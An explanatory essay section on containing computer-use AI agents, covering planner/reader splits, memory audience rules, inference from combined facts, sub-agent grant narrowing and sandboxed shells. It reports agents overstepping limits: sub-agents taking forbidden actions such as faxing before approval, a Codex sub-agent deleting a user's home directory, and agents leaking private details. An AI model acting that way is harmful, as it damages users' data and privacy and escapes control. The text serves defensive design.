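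### What the planned agent could still do

OSWorld tests agents on 369 tasks in programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP. Foerster and colleagues report that their design kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. Working normally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 tasks. With plans written in advance, it solved 62 of them within five attempts, but only 31 on the first. The five-attempt figure applies only if something can recognise which attempt succeeded. Foerster and colleagues also limited the normal agent to 15 steps, which cut its score to 37.7%, compared with a published 58.1% at 50 steps.

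The 19% improvement also reported for UI-TARS, a small open model, comes from extra attempts. UI-TARS had one attempt at each task when it worked alone and three when it worked with a planner. On the first attempt, it solved 51 of the 339 tasks that the benchmark can check automatically with the planner and 60 without it.

These results still show that an agent can do a fair amount of screen work without letting the planner see the screen. The models in the study are already old, and the choice of planner mattered more than the choice of reader, so stronger models may narrow the gap.

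The separate reader is the most promising part of the design for limiting incidental observation. The planner can run on a provider's servers while the reader runs on the user's machine, so the bank tab and the verification code would reach only the local model. On 60 tasks, the system solved 65% with UI-TARS as the reader and 68% with Claude, so a small local reader may be enough. The comparison favours UI-TARS, however, because the 60 tasks were ones UI-TARS had already solved by itself.

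The design cannot handle a request whose steps depend on what the agent reads. The planner can plan "Tell Priya that Thursday works" in advance, but it would have to read Priya's email to plan "Do whatever Priya asks."

### Many grants in one context

Suppose an agent receives Priya's thread on Monday, a colleague's confidential message on Tuesday and a draft contract on Wednesday. Each grant is narrow and ends with its task. But if the agent keeps one long conversation, or saves notes in a memory that it consults later, the text from all three ends up together. The agent needed a separate reference to reach each object, but once the text is in the model's context, the model can use any of it in any reply.

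Agents often fail to keep such material apart. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks involving email, documents and other applications. The agents disclosed something the setting's rules did not allow in 32.5% to 94.4% of single runs, depending on the agent. Leakage averaged 17.1% for credit-card information but 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. A hotel booking may be harder for models to judge because it is private only in relation to certain people, whereas a card number looks secret wherever it appears.

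Persistent memory causes similar problems. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites the benchmark CIMemories, on which frontier models misused individual facts about a user at rates of up to 69%. Checking each reply for forbidden facts would catch some of these disclosures, but *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret in its context, its harmless replies carry some information about it.

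A safer approach is to decide what may enter the context in the first place. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, records who was present when an agent learned each fact. Let Aud(*m*) be that audience for a memory *m*, and let V(*C*) be the people who can see the current conversation *C*. The agent may recall *m* only if:

```
V(C) ⊆ Aud(m)
```

The audience for the colleague's explanation is {user, colleague}. If the user is in a conversation with Priya, who is not in that set, the system leaves the explanation out of the context. If the system can't determine who is present, it admits only public facts. These sets resemble the permitted readers in Fides, but Liu's rule applies before the model reads anything.

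None of the forbidden facts entered the context in 79 synthetic scenarios, which follows from the rule as long as the software applies it correctly. Under this rule, an agent can still leak information when it acts. When the user is alone with the agent, everything in the memory is admissible, including the colleague's explanation. If the agent writes an email to Priya during that conversation, it does so with the explanation in its context. Liu does not claim to make such actions safe. A stricter version could count a message's intended recipients as viewers before the agent starts writing.

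### What permitted facts reveal together

An agent can learn something private even if every grant was appropriate. While finding a time to meet Ana, the agent learned only that the user was busy for an hour on Monday morning. If it later handles the user's expenses and sees a receipt for a taxi to a clinic that morning, it can guess that the user had a medical appointment.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 288 synthetic cases of this kind for *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. A public directory in a third session shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a certain clinic. The agent can connect the user to counselling only by combining sessions. It later gets an ordinary task that doesn't require that connection, such as making a packing list for the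 appointment.

The agent had instructions not to volunteer unnecessary private facts. It still stated the whole connection in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on which of six memory systems it used. When it received the full text of all earlier sessions, it did so in 22.9% of cases. These results come from a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which completed at most about a fifth of the tasks. A stronger model might be better at withholding private facts, but it might also be better at combining the clues.

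Searching the memory for sensitive words would not solve this. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues removed identifiers and other clues that linked the sessions but left the service, place and date visible. Removing these clues could change whether the agent stated the connection, so what it revealed depended on how the facts fitted together as well as on which facts it had.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a method that checks each request against the agent's earlier actions and blocks prohibited combinations. Each check takes about a quarter of a millisecond, but on AgentDojo the agents' task performance fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The method also requires someone to know which combinations to prohibit. When the agent stores the appointment date, the booking code may not exist yet, so nobody can tell that the date will become sensitive.

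### Narrower grants for sub-agents

Starting a fresh instance for each task prevents unrelated tasks from sharing a context. An agent can also divide one large task among sub-agents and give each only part of the material, but this works only if the limits apply to the sub-agents too.

Limits expressed in words often get lost when one agent delegates to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how a coordinating agent summarises the user's request and gives a sub-agent only part of it. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 600 office tasks with no attacker. In one task, an agent was supposed to draft a referral letter but not fax it until the user approved, yet the fax tool was available the whole time.

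A single agent took a forbidden action in at most 1% of tasks. In groups where supervisors delegated work to other agents, the rate was 11.7%, rising from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. Groups of equal agents had a rate of 0.7% but completed only 86.1% of tasks, compared with 97.1% for the supervised groups.

Xu and colleagues also describe a case from July 2026 in which a user asked a Codex agent to clean up one project folder and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to full access to the file system, which the request did not require. Sub-agents in current products often receive the same authority as the main agent. Chen and colleagues found that OpenCode's Explore agent, whose role is to look through code, could cause all 537 outcomes that the main agent could.

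*DelegateGuard* (2026) passes on a formal grant instead. A sub-agent's grant must satisfy these conditions:

```
purpose(child)     is the parent's purpose or part of it
data(child)        ⊆  data(parent)
operations(child)  ⊆  operations(parent)
recipients(child)  ⊆  recipients(parent)
depth(child)       <  depth(parent)
```

The depth limits how many more times an agent can delegate. For example, an agent that may read a confidential contract and send a summary to the user can start another agent to format the summary. The formatter may transform text and send it to the user, but it may not read files. If the first agent tries to add an outside web address as a recipient, the system refuses before the formatter starts.

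Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, provides some evidence that such narrowing matters. Agent libOS is a program that runs agents as separate processes with their own memory, and a child process receives only a narrowed grant. Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks with the full system and with individual protections switched off:

| Version | Unauthorised effects |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0 of 119 |
| Without narrowing for child processes | 1 of 120 |
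| Without separate memory areas | 2 of 121 |

The scripts deliberately tested these boundaries, so the results confirm that the protections have some effect. The results do not measure how often a real model would exceed the access it was granted, and three failures are too few to compare the two protections.

Narrowing can also prevent legitimate work. Xu and colleagues tested a policy that could only become stricter as it passed down the chain of agents. It blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that tasks required and cut task completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. This is probably because whoever narrows a grant has to guess what the next agent will need. Checking every call against the user's original request worked better, reducing forbidden actions for every model configuration and cutting completion by only 1.6 points overall. The forbidden actions were mostly sending, publishing or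 changing things, so the experiment provides little evidence about limiting what sub-agents read.

Sub-agents can also pass on what they read. If one reads the colleague's confidential message and returns a summary, that summary enters the coordinating agent's context, alongside everything the other sub-agents have returned. A sub-agent that can return only a weekday avoids most of this problem, but someone has to decide in advance that a weekday is enough.

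### Connections nobody counted

Miller's argument that separate groups of objects stay separate assumes that the designer has accounted for every connection. Two agents may run in virtual machines that look isolated but share a folder, a store of downloaded software or an account on a website. If one agent can write to any of these and the other can read it, the first can pass information to the second, even without a subtler route such as timing.

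Some of these connections exist for good reasons. Aegis OS gives each agent write access to a folder for publishing work within its organisation, which connects the agent to any others that can read the folder. Agent libOS labels the messages its processes send to each other and checks that the recipient may receive them. But Zhang says that Agent libOS is not an operating-system sandbox. An ordinary program that an agent is allowed to start may run with the user's full authority, and two such programs could exchange data through any file both can open.

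### Redesigned tools or safer surroundings

Zhang argues for replacing general tools with narrow ones, with Git, a program that tracks versions of code, as the main example. Git's command line accepts many options and reads settings that can start other programs or determine where data goes. An agent that can supply any arguments may therefore indirectly run code or choose where data is sent, even if a filter blocks the obvious commands.

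Agent libOS offers specific Git operations, such as inspecting changes, creating a branch or uploading to an address already in the project's settings. It has no operation for changing those settings or supplying a new address. An upload requires permission to use the project, and the system also checks whether the data may go to that destination. These limits hold only if the agent has no general shell, since it could use one to run the ordinary Git program.

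One objection to narrow tools is that an agent would need hundreds of them, and their descriptions would fill its context. In Zhang's test of 15 pairs of runs with one model, showing descriptions only when needed cut the initial description text from about 92 kilobytes to under 8. The agent reached the right result in every run, but needed an average of 6.6 model calls instead of 3.7. Building the tools is a more serious obstacle. Somebody has to write and maintain an interface for every program, and an agent cannot do anything the interface's designers left out.

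Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues for keeping the shell and having the operating system restrict it, along with any scripts and programs it starts. The user then sees fewer permission prompts, and the agent can work longer without help. This suits programming, where an agent may need a compiler, a test program and a script it has just written, in an order nobody planned.

The system in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) also lets the model read widely but checks each action before it happens. The log from a failed test may supply the name of the file to repair, once trusted code has checked that name, but its contents may not determine which tool is used, mark the repair as approved or trigger a second attempt. In 400 programming trials, the system completed 231 tasks safely and allowed no unauthorised actions. This helps protect against prompt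 injection but does not limit what the agent sees incidentally.

For programming, giving an agent a general shell in a restricted environment is a reasonable way to limit what it sees, because a project is already a fairly self-contained folder. Email has no such boundary. Priya's message is in the same account as the password reset links, so an agent given the whole account in a disposable machine could still read the links. For email, building a narrow interface is worth the effort.

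A task can use both. If the user asks an agent to add Priya's agenda to a project's planning document, a mail broker could copy only the email attachment with her agenda into the disposable machine. The agent could then use any command to work on the document, while the rest of the mailbox would stay outside the machine.
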